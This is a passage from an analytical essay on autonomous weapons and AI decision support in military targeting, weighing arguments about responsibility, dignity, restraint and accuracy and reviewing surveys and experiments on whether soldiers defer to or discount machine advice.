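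If responsibility is shared, most of it falls on the buying office, which knew of the fault and only had to pass on a warning. The developer gave that warning but had also built a screen that showed an old figure without a date. The commander let six hours pass without arranging a fresh look. This division of blame is the most convincing because it reflects what each of them knew and could have done, but it depends on an investigator finding the developer's warning in the ministry's files. A minister who had accepted responsibility in advance for whatever the system did would owe the families an answer but would not be guilty of the buying office's failure.

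With a live drone feed and twenty minutes to study it, the officer would probably have seen the families. If she had seen them and still confirmed the strike, she would be responsible for their deaths and could not blame a frozen feed.

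## Would more accurate machines make human judgment unnecessary?

In the warehouse case, a reliable program analyzing a live drone feed might have detected the families just as the officer would, and fatigue or time pressure would not have affected it. If machines come to make fewer mistakes than people, a rule that a person must decide could lead to more deaths.

### The case for letting machines decide

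The roboticist Ronald Arkin made this case in his 2013 essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He begins with the record of human soldiers, arguing that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". He writes that soldiers commit atrocities because they want revenge, see the enemy as less than human, lack training, or face pressure to produce a high body count, and that some enjoy the power of killing. About 150 years of humanitarian law have not ended these atrocities.

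He thinks a robot could do better for several reasons:

- It doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, where a soldier in danger may shoot first.
- It feels no fear or anger.
- It can combine reports from many sensors faster than a person can.
- It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin's example is the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
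- It can watch the soldiers it works with and report their crimes.

Arkin argues that if robots obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers do, they would save civilians, and armed forces might have a moral duty to use them. He points out that Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban on such weapons, had described a moral imperative to use precision-guided munitions in cities.

Arkin's claim is conditional. His laboratory had tested only a prototype, and only in simulation. He did not expect success to come soon or easily, and he supported a moratorium in the meantime. In a later article, he limited such weapons to high-intensity wars between states and to narrow missions such as countering snipers, guarding the edge of a demilitarised zone and clearing rooms. Clearing rooms is an odd choice, since families may be inside. Machine perception has improved enormously since 2013, so dismissing Arkin's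 condition as far-fetched is no longer enough.

In a March 2018 paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons, the American government said it expected automated targeting to lower the risk to civilians (described in Ringquist and Thompson, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, 2026). According to Shany and Shereshevsky in *Programmed to Obey* (2025), some legal scholars think the law could even require autonomous weapons if they reduced suffering and somebody remained accountable. Even Sparrow, who introduced the responsibility gap into this debate, conceded in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics admit, although he still opposed such targeting.

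Arkin compares a machine with a soldier, but an armed force can also combine the two. It could let a person cancel any attack that the machine proposes but not start one. Even an angry or frightened person couldn't then add a wrongful attack. Suppose that the machine alone would wrongly attack 20 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles, and a person alone would attack 50. If their mistakes are independent and an attack requires both to agree, they would wrongly attack only one. More real targets would escape, and some of them may go on to kill people. If the person just accepts the machine's label, the figure returns to 20. Still, the greater accuracy of machines is a much better reason to limit people's power to start attacks than to take away their power to cancel them.

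A low error rate also doesn't guarantee few deaths. If a machine halves the share of attacks that kill the wrong people, but its owners attack ten times as often, five times as many attacks will kill the wrong people. The ethicist Christian Enemark warns in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, that machines might cause less unjust harm in each incident and still make the world more violent, if they speed up attack and defence so much that conflicts escalate. He also objects to using human frailty as the benchmark, because the standard for machines would fall if soldiers' behaviour got worse.

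### Recognising a target and judging an attack

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos accepts that software might have helped by flagging contradictions between his sources, but he thinks letting a machine decide would be a mistake.

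His reason is that recognising things differs from judging them. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little they could mistake for a target. In a ruined street, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to work out which from behaviour and context. Enemark similarly argues that detecting a rifle's shape with a sensor is not the same as judging who is carrying it and why.

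It is risky to base the case for human judgment on what machines can't do. Current models can describe a whole scene and suggest what the people in it are doing, and they may become better at this than a frightened twenty-year-old soldier. Ramos writes that "AI computes; it does not judge", but for a child at risk of being shot, whether the weapon fires matters more than whether the process behind it counts as judgment.

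The distinction is more convincing for proportionality. Whether a truck is carrying ammunition is a matter of fact, so testers can count a machine's right and wrong answers. But they have no answer key for whether destroying the truck is worth two civilian lives. They can measure how often a machine agrees with a panel of experienced commanders, but agreement doesn't establish accuracy. Since military advantage and civilian lives have no common measure, Enemark concludes that comparing them requires a human. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey warns in a 2025 policy note for HCSS, a Dutch security think tank, that decision-support tools may reduce proportionality to a numerical calculation.

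Greater accuracy can't determine how much a military gain is worth, so whoever builds the machine must decide that some other way. Commanders may not weigh lives better than a machine would, since they also have no correct answers to check against and they disagree with one another.

### Dignity

Many people feel that something is wrong when a machine kills a person, even if it picks the right target. Shany and Shereshevsky describe two versions of this objection. In one, a machine cannot understand or value the life it takes, so it treats its victim as a mere object. In the other, which they take from Peter Asaro, justice depends on human reasoning, so people cannot delegate it to an automatic process.

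One objection to the dignity argument is that a missile doesn't value anyone's life either. Its defenders can answer that the person who fires the missile does, or at least could. But people also build autonomous weapons, set their limits and release them. Shany and Shereshevsky ask how these decisions differ morally from a soldier's decision to fire at coordinates sent by a distant headquarters, and defenders of either version of the argument have no clear answer.

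Landmines are a harder case for the dignity argument, because nobody decides whether to kill the particular person who steps on one. One can consistently say that mines are an affront to dignity too, but then so is much ordinary shelling, where the gunners know only a grid reference. The dignity argument would then count against a good deal of modern warfare, whether or not it involves AI.

Human killing is not always respectful, either. A soldier can understand that the victim is human and still kill out of hatred. Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that anyone who praises soldiers' compassion must also count the times they lacked it and killed civilians on purpose.

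Dignity also has to be weighed against safety. If an autonomous weapon would halve the number of villagers killed by mistake, it is hard to see how anyone could ask the villagers to accept twice the danger so that a person makes the decision. The dignity argument has some force where the gain in safety is small, particularly when a system singles out individuals. Even then, it requires someone to consider the person who will die. An officer who approves a name without opening the file shows that person no more respect than leaving the decision to software would.

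### Judgment as a skill

Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, focus on how accurate machines affect the people who use them. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and to choose well. People acquire it by practice, just as they become brave by doing brave things. A commander who repeatedly accepts a machine's recommendations gets used to not deliberating and slowly loses the ability to do it. Ringquist and Thompson call this "moral deskilling" and think it can happen even when the recommendations are better than the commander's own judgment would have been.

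They recommend that officers learn to plan both with and without AI. They don't want commanders to give it up, and they say that someone who routinely ignores a helpful tool lacks prudence. Their argument comes from Aristotle, not from measurements of commanders, so it doesn't show how quickly the loss occurs or how much practice would prevent it.

Even if machines became more accurate than people, human judgment would still matter. A headquarters may lose its software to jamming or damage and have to manage without it, though this reason weakens as systems become more dependable. A more lasting reason is that somebody has to notice when a machine's judgments are no longer good. If developers trained a system on the decisions of experienced commanders, and the next generation of commanders learned the job by agreeing with the system, nobody would have an independent standard for correcting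 it.

This argument gives little support to the usual remedy of having a person approve every strike, because someone who approves eighty strikes in a shift is practising approval rather than judgment. To maintain their judgment, officers would need to make fewer decisions, have time to work through them, and make some of them before seeing the machine's answer.

### Holding back where the law permits an attack

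During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed. But he also didn't shoot because the man no longer looked like a "Fascist" to him, only like a fellow creature. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such stories, and Shany and Shereshevsky build their own argument on them. They grant, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons might follow the law better than people do, and object to them anyway:

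1. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but never oblige them to.
2. How destructive a war becomes therefore depends partly on how often people who may attack decide not to.
3. People can decide this at the last moment, out of pity, on principle or for no reason they could explain.
4. An autonomous weapon has no such freedom, and attacks whenever its rules allow.
5. Replacing people with such weapons could therefore turn a selective use of lawful force into the full use of it, all the time and against every lawful target.

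Another argument for human judgment is about dignity and doesn't depend on compassion. As long as a person makes the decision, both the attacker and the target can believe things might still turn out differently, whereas with an autonomous weapon the outcome is fixed in advance. Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur, similarly worried that machines would remove the moments when a soldier thinks "it's lawful, but it's awful".

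The fourth step is too strong. A commander can set a machine to do less than the law permits, for instance to attack only vehicles and never people on foot. But a machine can't hold back for a reason nobody thought of beforehand, and few programmers would have written a rule to spare a man who was holding up his trousers. Human attackers don't always have Orwell's opportunity either. A gunner firing at a map reference fifteen kilometres away never sees the people there, although a drone pilot with a camera might.

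Shany and Shereshevsky concede that their argument might no longer hold if machines reduced suffering dramatically, and that it would lose some of its strength if engineers built machines that imitated human restraint. They see few signs that any state plans to build such machines, and point out that a machine that copied human behaviour might also copy fear and revenge.

They also don't extend the argument to decision-support systems, because a person who receives a recommendation can still refuse it. They think the formal ability to choose is enough, and compare the person to a soldier under heavy pressure from comrades, whom courts still hold responsible. This is less convincing, because Orwell could spare the man because he saw him. An officer who has ninety seconds to review a name and a score is formally just as free to refuse, but she sees nothing that would prompt mercy.

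### More lawful targets

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes another way restraint can disappear, and this one does apply to decision support. Armed forces have always left many lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they couldn't find or attack them all. Software weakens that last limit. In Shereshevsky's example, a human-led process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system might generate 50 in a day. At that rate, the system would produce 18,250 targets in a year.

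The law has no rule that would obviously stop this, because proportionality applies to each attack separately. Suppose every strike in the illustration is expected to kill one civilian, and this is never excessive. The slower process leads to 100 civilian deaths a year and the faster one to 18,250, but no strike is unlawful. This could happen even if the system were perfectly accurate and a conscientious person approved each target. Shereshevsky thinks the danger is greatest where the two sides hate each other, because moral and practical reasons for restraint are already weak there.

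Among the responses that he and Shany have explored is a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. It could take either of two forms:

- The law could presume that a strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.
- It could permit strikes that harm civilians only against high-value targets.

The threshold would do little to limit the number of strikes. If it were five civilian deaths per strike, thousands of strikes that each killed two civilians would still be lawful. Restricting strikes to high-value targets would address the problem better because it would mean fewer strikes. But Shereshevsky acknowledges that somebody would have to define "high-value", and that either restriction might encourage defenders to hide more of their soldiers and equipment among civilians. An army could also avoid the rule by claiming that an analyst had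 found the target without AI.

Shereshevsky presents all this as theory. He says nobody yet knows whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software, or would attack as widely as their staff could manage. The figures that journalists and governments have reported from Gaza and Iran are relevant, but they can't show what would have happened without it.

### What people in nine countries think

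Several of these arguments appeal to a moral intuition about machines that kill, so it is worth asking how many people share it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each country. Six of the countries are European (Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland), and the others are the United States, China and Taiwan. The polling company Ipsos ran it online from late January to early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), so 4 is neutral. Three of the uses were non-lethal and three lethal, and within each group the uses gave the machine progressively more control. These are the average ratings in four of the countries:

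| Use of AI | Germany | France | Italy | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.19 | 5.08 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 5.10 | 4.94 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 5.14 | 4.71 |
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 5.04 | 4.67 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 4.45 |
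| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.65 | 3.89 |

In all nine countries, people preferred the non-lethal uses, taken together, to the lethal ones and gave the fully autonomous lethal system the lowest rating. But that rating fell below neutral only in the United Kingdom. Support was higher overall in China and Taiwan, where the gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was also smaller.

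The same people rated how much they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. Average agreement in the four countries in the table was between 6.12 and 6.17 out of 7. Taken literally, this should rule out the last system, but Germans, for example, rated it slightly better than neutral. The wording may partly explain this, because the question about that system described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units" and didn't mention people. About a quarter of the Germans did not rate that system.

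Support for the six uses was more closely linked to general attitudes to technology than to moral principle. Each extra point of belief that AI benefits society went with 0.45 points more support on average. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no connection with support overall. It did go with lower ratings for the fully autonomous system, but even there the link with belief in AI's benefits was about four times as strong. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they expected enemies to use it. The survey can't establish what caused any of these differences.

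Opinion polls have some bearing on the law, though they can't show that a practice is right, since majorities have approved of terrible things. The Martens clause, a treaty provision more than a century old, refers to "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases the treaties don't cover. Shany and Shereshevsky suggest using it to support a requirement of human control, though lawyers dispute its scope. The survey offers some evidence for using the clause against fully autonomous killing, but hardly any for using it against decision support.

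The results matter for ethics mainly because they show that unease about autonomous killing is widespread and not limited to campaigners. They also suggest that many people haven't worked out what their principle implies. The considered views of people living under threat from such weapons would count for more, but the survey didn't cover Ukraine or any other active war zone.

### If the machine were perfectly accurate

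Imagine a system that never mistakes a civilian for a soldier and predicts exactly who will die in any strike. It gives a brigade commander a list of fifty military targets and the number of civilians a strike on each would kill.

If a machine never misidentified a target, people would not need to check its targets for mistakes. The argument that humans catch errors would no longer apply, and neither would most of what Ramos says about confusing streets. Responsibility would also be less of a worry, since the machine would not kill anyone through misidentification. The dignity argument would still apply because it never depended on mistakes, but it would have to be weighed against the largest possible gain in safety.

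The commander still has to decide whether three deaths are too many for one ammunition truck. If the system also gave the verdict that the best military lawyers would give, she could perhaps leave that decision to the system for a while. The argument about moral skill would then show only that other people must keep practicing their own judgment so that they can revise the system's standards.

Greater accuracy weakens the restraint argument least. Even if all fifty strikes on a list are lawful, the commander is free to order only three, because the war is nearly over or because she doesn't want to flatten the town. A more accurate machine can't make that decision unnecessary, and by finding more targets it makes the decision more important. But she can make it once, for the whole list. The argument therefore gives her a reason to limit the number and kind of attacks, but only a weaker reason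 to have a person approve each one, which is the chance that the person will show unplanned mercy.

Real systems do make mistakes, so the case for a person at each strike depends heavily on whether people catch them.

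## Do people question what an AI system tells them?

A person who checks a machine's output may accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Writers on military AI worry mostly about people accepting wrong answers. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without evidence, that commanders will rubber-stamp targeting software's output. Rejecting a right answer can also kill people, as in the USS *Vincennes* case.

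Researchers test for both mistakes by giving people a simulated military decision with advice and recording how they use it. Some studies compare people's decisions with the right answer to count mistakes. Others compare how people treat information from software and from a human analyst. This shows which source people prefer, but someone who approved nearly everything from both would show no preference and still be a poor safeguard.

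### Earlier experiments

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran one of the largest experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were the most reluctant to take its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew more. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. If knowledge causes the difference, a short introductory course could make soldiers worse at judging AI advice until further teaching improved their judgment. Few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's quiz questions about it correctly (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*).

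Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, found that people deferred more strongly in simulated life-or-death decisions. UC Merced's press release *Study* (2024) reports that about two-thirds of participants let a robot change their minds when it disagreed with them. The advice was random, and the experimenters had told participants that the robot had limited capabilities and might be wrong.

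Deferring to random advice makes people less accurate. If someone's first answers are right 70% of the time and they switch to the robot's answer in two out of three disagreements, they will end up right only about 57% of the time. This is because random advice is as likely to contradict a right answer as a wrong one, and most of their first answers were right. Telling people that a machine can be wrong evidently doesn't make them discount its advice enough.

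### West Point cadets and an aircraft task

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds, which worked as follows:

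1. The participant had ten or seven seconds to classify the aircraft.
2. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, called the aircraft friendly or hostile. The participant also read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.
3. The participant saw their first answer again and either confirmed it or changed it.

The experimenters randomly varied the type of adviser, how its testing was described and whether its advice was correct. In some rounds, people received no advice. Kahn and colleagues counted mistakes only in the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

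| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change to the right answer when the AI gave it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated share misled when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows seem to be based on more trials than Kahn and colleagues describe. They write that they looked for cases in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals match all the easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong. The cadets had 1,180 easier trials in total, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI adviser, which gives about 524 trials, close to the 516 in the table. The advice was wrong in only about half of these trials, so 3.9% understates how often wrong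 advice misled the cadets.

The last row is a better guide because it comes from a statistical model that Kahn and colleagues restricted to trials with wrong advice. Even these figures probably understate how easily people give way to wrong advice, because it can't mislead someone who has already given the same wrong answer.

The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. About 258 of the cadets' trials should have come with correct advice. If cadets really rejected it 229 times, they did so almost nine times out of ten. The count much more likely includes everyone who kept their first answer, even when that answer was already right. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so many of their first answers were probably right too. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. They still conclude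 that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, and that cadets were about as averse to algorithms as civilians, but the counts are too crude to support either conclusion.

The finding about wrong advice is stronger, because the gap between cadets and civilians remained after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The estimate for cadets is imprecise because they made few of these mistakes (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%).

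West Point introduces every cadet to AI. The cadets knew more about it than the civilians did, and 14% of them answered both quiz questions correctly. But in the model, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice, so something else may have protected the cadets, such as their general military training or whatever qualities got them into West Point. They were also much better at the task. The civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have got them about 50%, and people who are nearly guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

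Cadets also responded more than civilians to what they read about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made almost no difference to them. The civilians hardly reacted to either fact. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust was better calibrated. Asking how well a system has been tested is a good habit, but in this experiment advice from the "tested" adviser was just as likely to be wrong. The cadets were relying on a one-sentence assurance that a supplier could write for any product.

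The two surveys were three years apart, and chatbots became part of ordinary life in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft from its wings doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but people's willingness to take an algorithm's advice may depend on it. The cadets were also volunteers. The course director invited 529, and 45% completed the survey, for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. Those who did may have been more conscientious or more interested in the subject than the rest.

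The experiment also covers only errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice. It could not test errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alert, since participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. Errors of omission matter a great deal in targeting. The watch officer in the earlier example made one when she confirmed the strike on the warehouse, because nothing on her screen showed that families had moved in.

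### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, came closer to real targeting. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses to choose targets, and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants judged possible strikes using intelligence from either the software or human analysts.

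*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project description, suggests that people might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because they worry about the software's limits and about who would be accountable for a mistake. In the project's experiments, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from an AI tool, and the gap was largest where the expected civilian harm was high. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

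This is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers automatically do what the software recommends. The sample was large, the participants were military personnel, and the screen resembled one that armed forces actually use. But a preference for human intelligence doesn't show that people would catch the software's mistakes. If officers approved 80% of the strikes that human analysts proposed and 70% of those that software proposed, they would be averse to the algorithm by this measure, but they might still approve most of its bad recommendations.

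Officers are right to prefer human analysts to the software if the analysts are more reliable. The law's rule on precautions is also meant to produce roughly this extra hesitation before a strike that may kill many civilians. But if the software was right, hesitating may allow the target to go on to kill people.

The researchers also tested the effect of explanations. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky's own summary goes further, saying more detailed information eliminated the gap between the software and the human analysts.

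An explanation that makes people more willing to follow a machine helps when the machine is right, but could get more people killed when it is wrong. To test whether explanations help people catch mistakes, an experiment would have to attach them to both good and bad recommendations and count how many of each people approved. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or take too much effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

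Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations, but its findings fit what American officers say about themselves. Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, asking them about imaginary AI systems whose features varied at random. The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, and when people kept some control over it. Kahn and colleagues summarise Lushenko's research, some of it with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, as showing that military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Surveys like these measure what officers think they would trust, which may differ from what they do when an AI system gives them a recommendation.

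### Labels on a gunner's screen

People can also ignore the software. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment with trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each participant played a gunner who used a remote weapon from 500 metres away to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The rules allowed the gunner to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

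The participants watched twelve clips of about twenty seconds each. In half of them, a stranger came out of a cabin holding a rifle or a camera, dressed as a soldier or a civilian. In the others, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. About a third of the clips had correct labels on the screen, like those of software that detects and names objects, another third had wrong labels, and the rest had none. Participants shot by clicking the mouse, and the correct decision was to shoot only people with a rifle or gun.

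In the first round, with 54 participants, the labels had no significant effect on whether people decided correctly. The researchers suspected the footage was so clear that nobody needed help, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with 27 different participants. Correct decisions fell from 78% to 69%, but the labels still had no significant effect. In the blurred cabin clips, participants were right 72% of the time with wrong labels, 69% with correct labels and 67% with no labels. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

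*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, points out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both expect soldiers to pay attention to it. Optimists think the software will prevent mistakes, and pessimists think it will make soldiers careless. In this experiment, the labels made no detectable difference, apparently because people were confident enough in what they saw for themselves.

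Most participants remained sure they had decided well even when they had not. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimate from their model that, in the clear footage, participants facing someone in military clothing decided correctly 94% of the time if the person held a rifle but only 32% if the person held the camera, which had an unusual shape. Participants would therefore have shot someone holding the camera about two times out of three. These estimates are for clips with wrong labels, but the researchers found no significant improvement with correct ones. They also conclude that participants tended to hesitate before shooting, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates. Following a correct label could have saved the person with the camera, so deciding independently of the machine did not guarantee good judgment.

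The experiment can't rule out that labels sometimes matter. With only 27 people in the blurred round, it could have missed a moderate effect. A larger share of participants said that correct labels had helped them in the blurred clips (38%) than in the clear ones (29%). Some also complained that the clips were slow and the enemy was always obvious, so they had plenty of time to work things out without the labels.

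Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels as soon as they noticed a mistake. Ignoring the labels was sensible because about half of them were wrong, but Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues treat the loss of trust as a sign that trust in AI is fragile. They suggest that future experiments use labels that are right 80% of the time.

### Moral advice after three months together

The experiments so far concern either facts, such as what someone is holding, or the decision to approve a strike. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) tested whether a machine could also change people's views about whose lives should come first. It is the closest to a study of repeated use, because 62 American military cadets worked with an adviser for three months on command-and-control exercises as part of a course. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21.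 Both did the same jobs, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

The cadets then had to choose among five options in an imaginary war. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers and saving all the civilians to the reverse. They chose first without advice. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which in this case meant letting more civilians die, and the cadets chose again. Finally, the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

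After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive: the robot changed the minds of 20 out of 41 cadets, and the human 10 out of 21. When the advice was reversed, 28 of those 30 changed again, and every cadet who moved at this stage moved towards protecting civilians. About a third of all the cadets ended up more protective of civilians than when they started, and only one ended up less protective.

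Several cadets with a robot adviser wrote that they didn't trust its morals. One objected that it was a computer program that saw only the end goal. As a group, the cadets with a robot adviser still changed their answers about as often as those with a human adviser, so people's stated distrust of a machine is a poor guide to whether it influences them.

It is less clear that the cadets were deferring to the adviser. It may have reminded them of something they had neglected, and changing one's mind for that reason is part of good judgment. Very few cadets explained their choice by saying they were just following the adviser. But a cadet who changes position and then changes back within minutes, at the same adviser's prompting, doesn't seem to have a settled view about how many civilians may die. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without advice, so it can't separate reflection from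 obedience. It also had no group that met the robot for the first time on the day of the test, so we can't tell what effect the three months had.

### Why the results differ

These experiments appear to disagree. The people in Merced deferred to a robot that gave random advice, the Israeli personnel distrusted a realistic targeting system, and the Australian trainees ignored labels. The results differ partly because only some of the researchers compared people's decisions with a right answer. The rest of the disagreement probably has several causes, though no experiment has varied them all.

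One is whether people can check the advice for themselves. The Australians could see the object in the person's hand, or thought they could, and the West Point results cover only rounds in which participants had enough visual information to identify the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues left out the rounds in which one of the three features was completely hidden, because participants couldn't verify the advice. An officer judging a truck under trees at night is in a situation more like those excluded rounds, so her commander can learn little about how she will respond to bad advice from a finding that people resist it when they can see it is bad.

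Similarly, expertise gives people grounds for rejecting a machine's answer that novices often lack. This may explain part of the gap between the cadets and the civilians. For the same reason, results from aircraft recognition, which people can practise with feedback, may not apply to judgments about which residents of a city are fighters.

High stakes seem to make people more cautious about machines, at least when the machine proposes an attack. Shereshevsky cites other research in which people were reluctant to rely on algorithms for risky decisions, and the Israeli participants were most reluctant when many civilians might die. But the Merced participants also made simulated life-and-death decisions, so high stakes can't be enough to prevent overtrust.

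Time pressure is a plausible cause, but these experiments do not isolate its effect. The Australians had twenty seconds and felt no urgency. The West Point participants had seven or ten seconds, but Kahn and colleagues also varied how much of the aircraft was hidden, and they report no separate effect of the time limit. The time people need may also depend on the task, since ninety seconds could be ample for recognising a tail fin but far too little for reading a target file.

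The way advice reaches people also differs. Participants in the aircraft task and the moral dilemma gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so they had something to compare it with, and perhaps some pride in defending their answer. A targeting officer usually sees the recommendation first and may never form her own view. The aircraft experiments may therefore make people look more independent than they would be at work. A robot that openly disagrees is also harder to ignore than a word next to a box on a screen.

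The most important difference may be how often the advice is wrong. It was random in Merced, and wrong in about half of the West Point trials that included advice and about half of the labelled Australian clips. No armed force would keep a system that bad, so real systems should be right much more often, and this can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

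A participant who sees eight labels, half of them wrong, will soon notice a mistake and become suspicious. An officer who reviews 100 recommendations from a system that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes at all. After some months, with little feedback on which strikes were mistakes, it would take unusual discipline to examine the next recommendation as carefully as the first. Experiments with very unreliable advice will tend to miss this problem, so the low rates of automation bias they find are only weak evidence that the rates would be low with reliable systems.

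### Conditions that no experiment has reproduced

The West Point survey involved ten decisions and took a median of twelve minutes. The Australian session involved twelve decisions and took about twenty minutes. In a large air campaign, an analyst may face hundreds of recommendations over months, on little sleep and under pressure from a superior who wants more targets by morning. No experiment has reproduced these conditions. The study in which cadets spent three months with a robot comes closest, but the researchers tested them on a single dilemma at the end, and nobody was pressing them to approve anything.

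These conditions may well matter more than individual psychology. Some journalists have reported that Israeli officers' checks in Gaza lasted less than a minute. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that, if so, the likely reasons were automation bias, pressure to produce and approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. An experiment that finds no automation bias in rested volunteers has not tested the effects of that pressure or fatigue.

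Orders can have the same effect as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that a headquarters might adopt procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such a procedure isn't showing automation bias, because senior people made the mistake when they wrote it, but the wrong target still gets approved. Kahn and colleagues think researchers could study this in laboratory experiments with whole teams. So far, participants have mostly decided alone, without pressure from a commander.

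Participants in these experiments also faced no consequences for their mistakes. It isn't obvious how real consequences would change people's behavior. An officer might check more carefully because she fears killing a family, or approve faster because she fears for a patrol under fire. If she expects blame for overruling the software but not for agreeing with it, she also has an incentive to agree, which survey participants do not have.

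Most of the participants were also young. The West Point cadets averaged about 23 and the participants with the robot adviser about 19, and few of the Australians had seen combat. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid- or late-career officers, who may be more or less prone to bias. Experienced officers might recognise a bad recommendation sooner, or might have grown used to trusting whatever their staff gave them.

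None of this work tests the kind of AI agent that worries Davidovic, either, because participants in the aircraft and gunner experiments had their own picture to compare with the advice. The evidence about long campaigns comes from real wars, where nobody assigns good and bad advice at random and outsiders rarely see the records.

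## What has happened to human judgment in combat?

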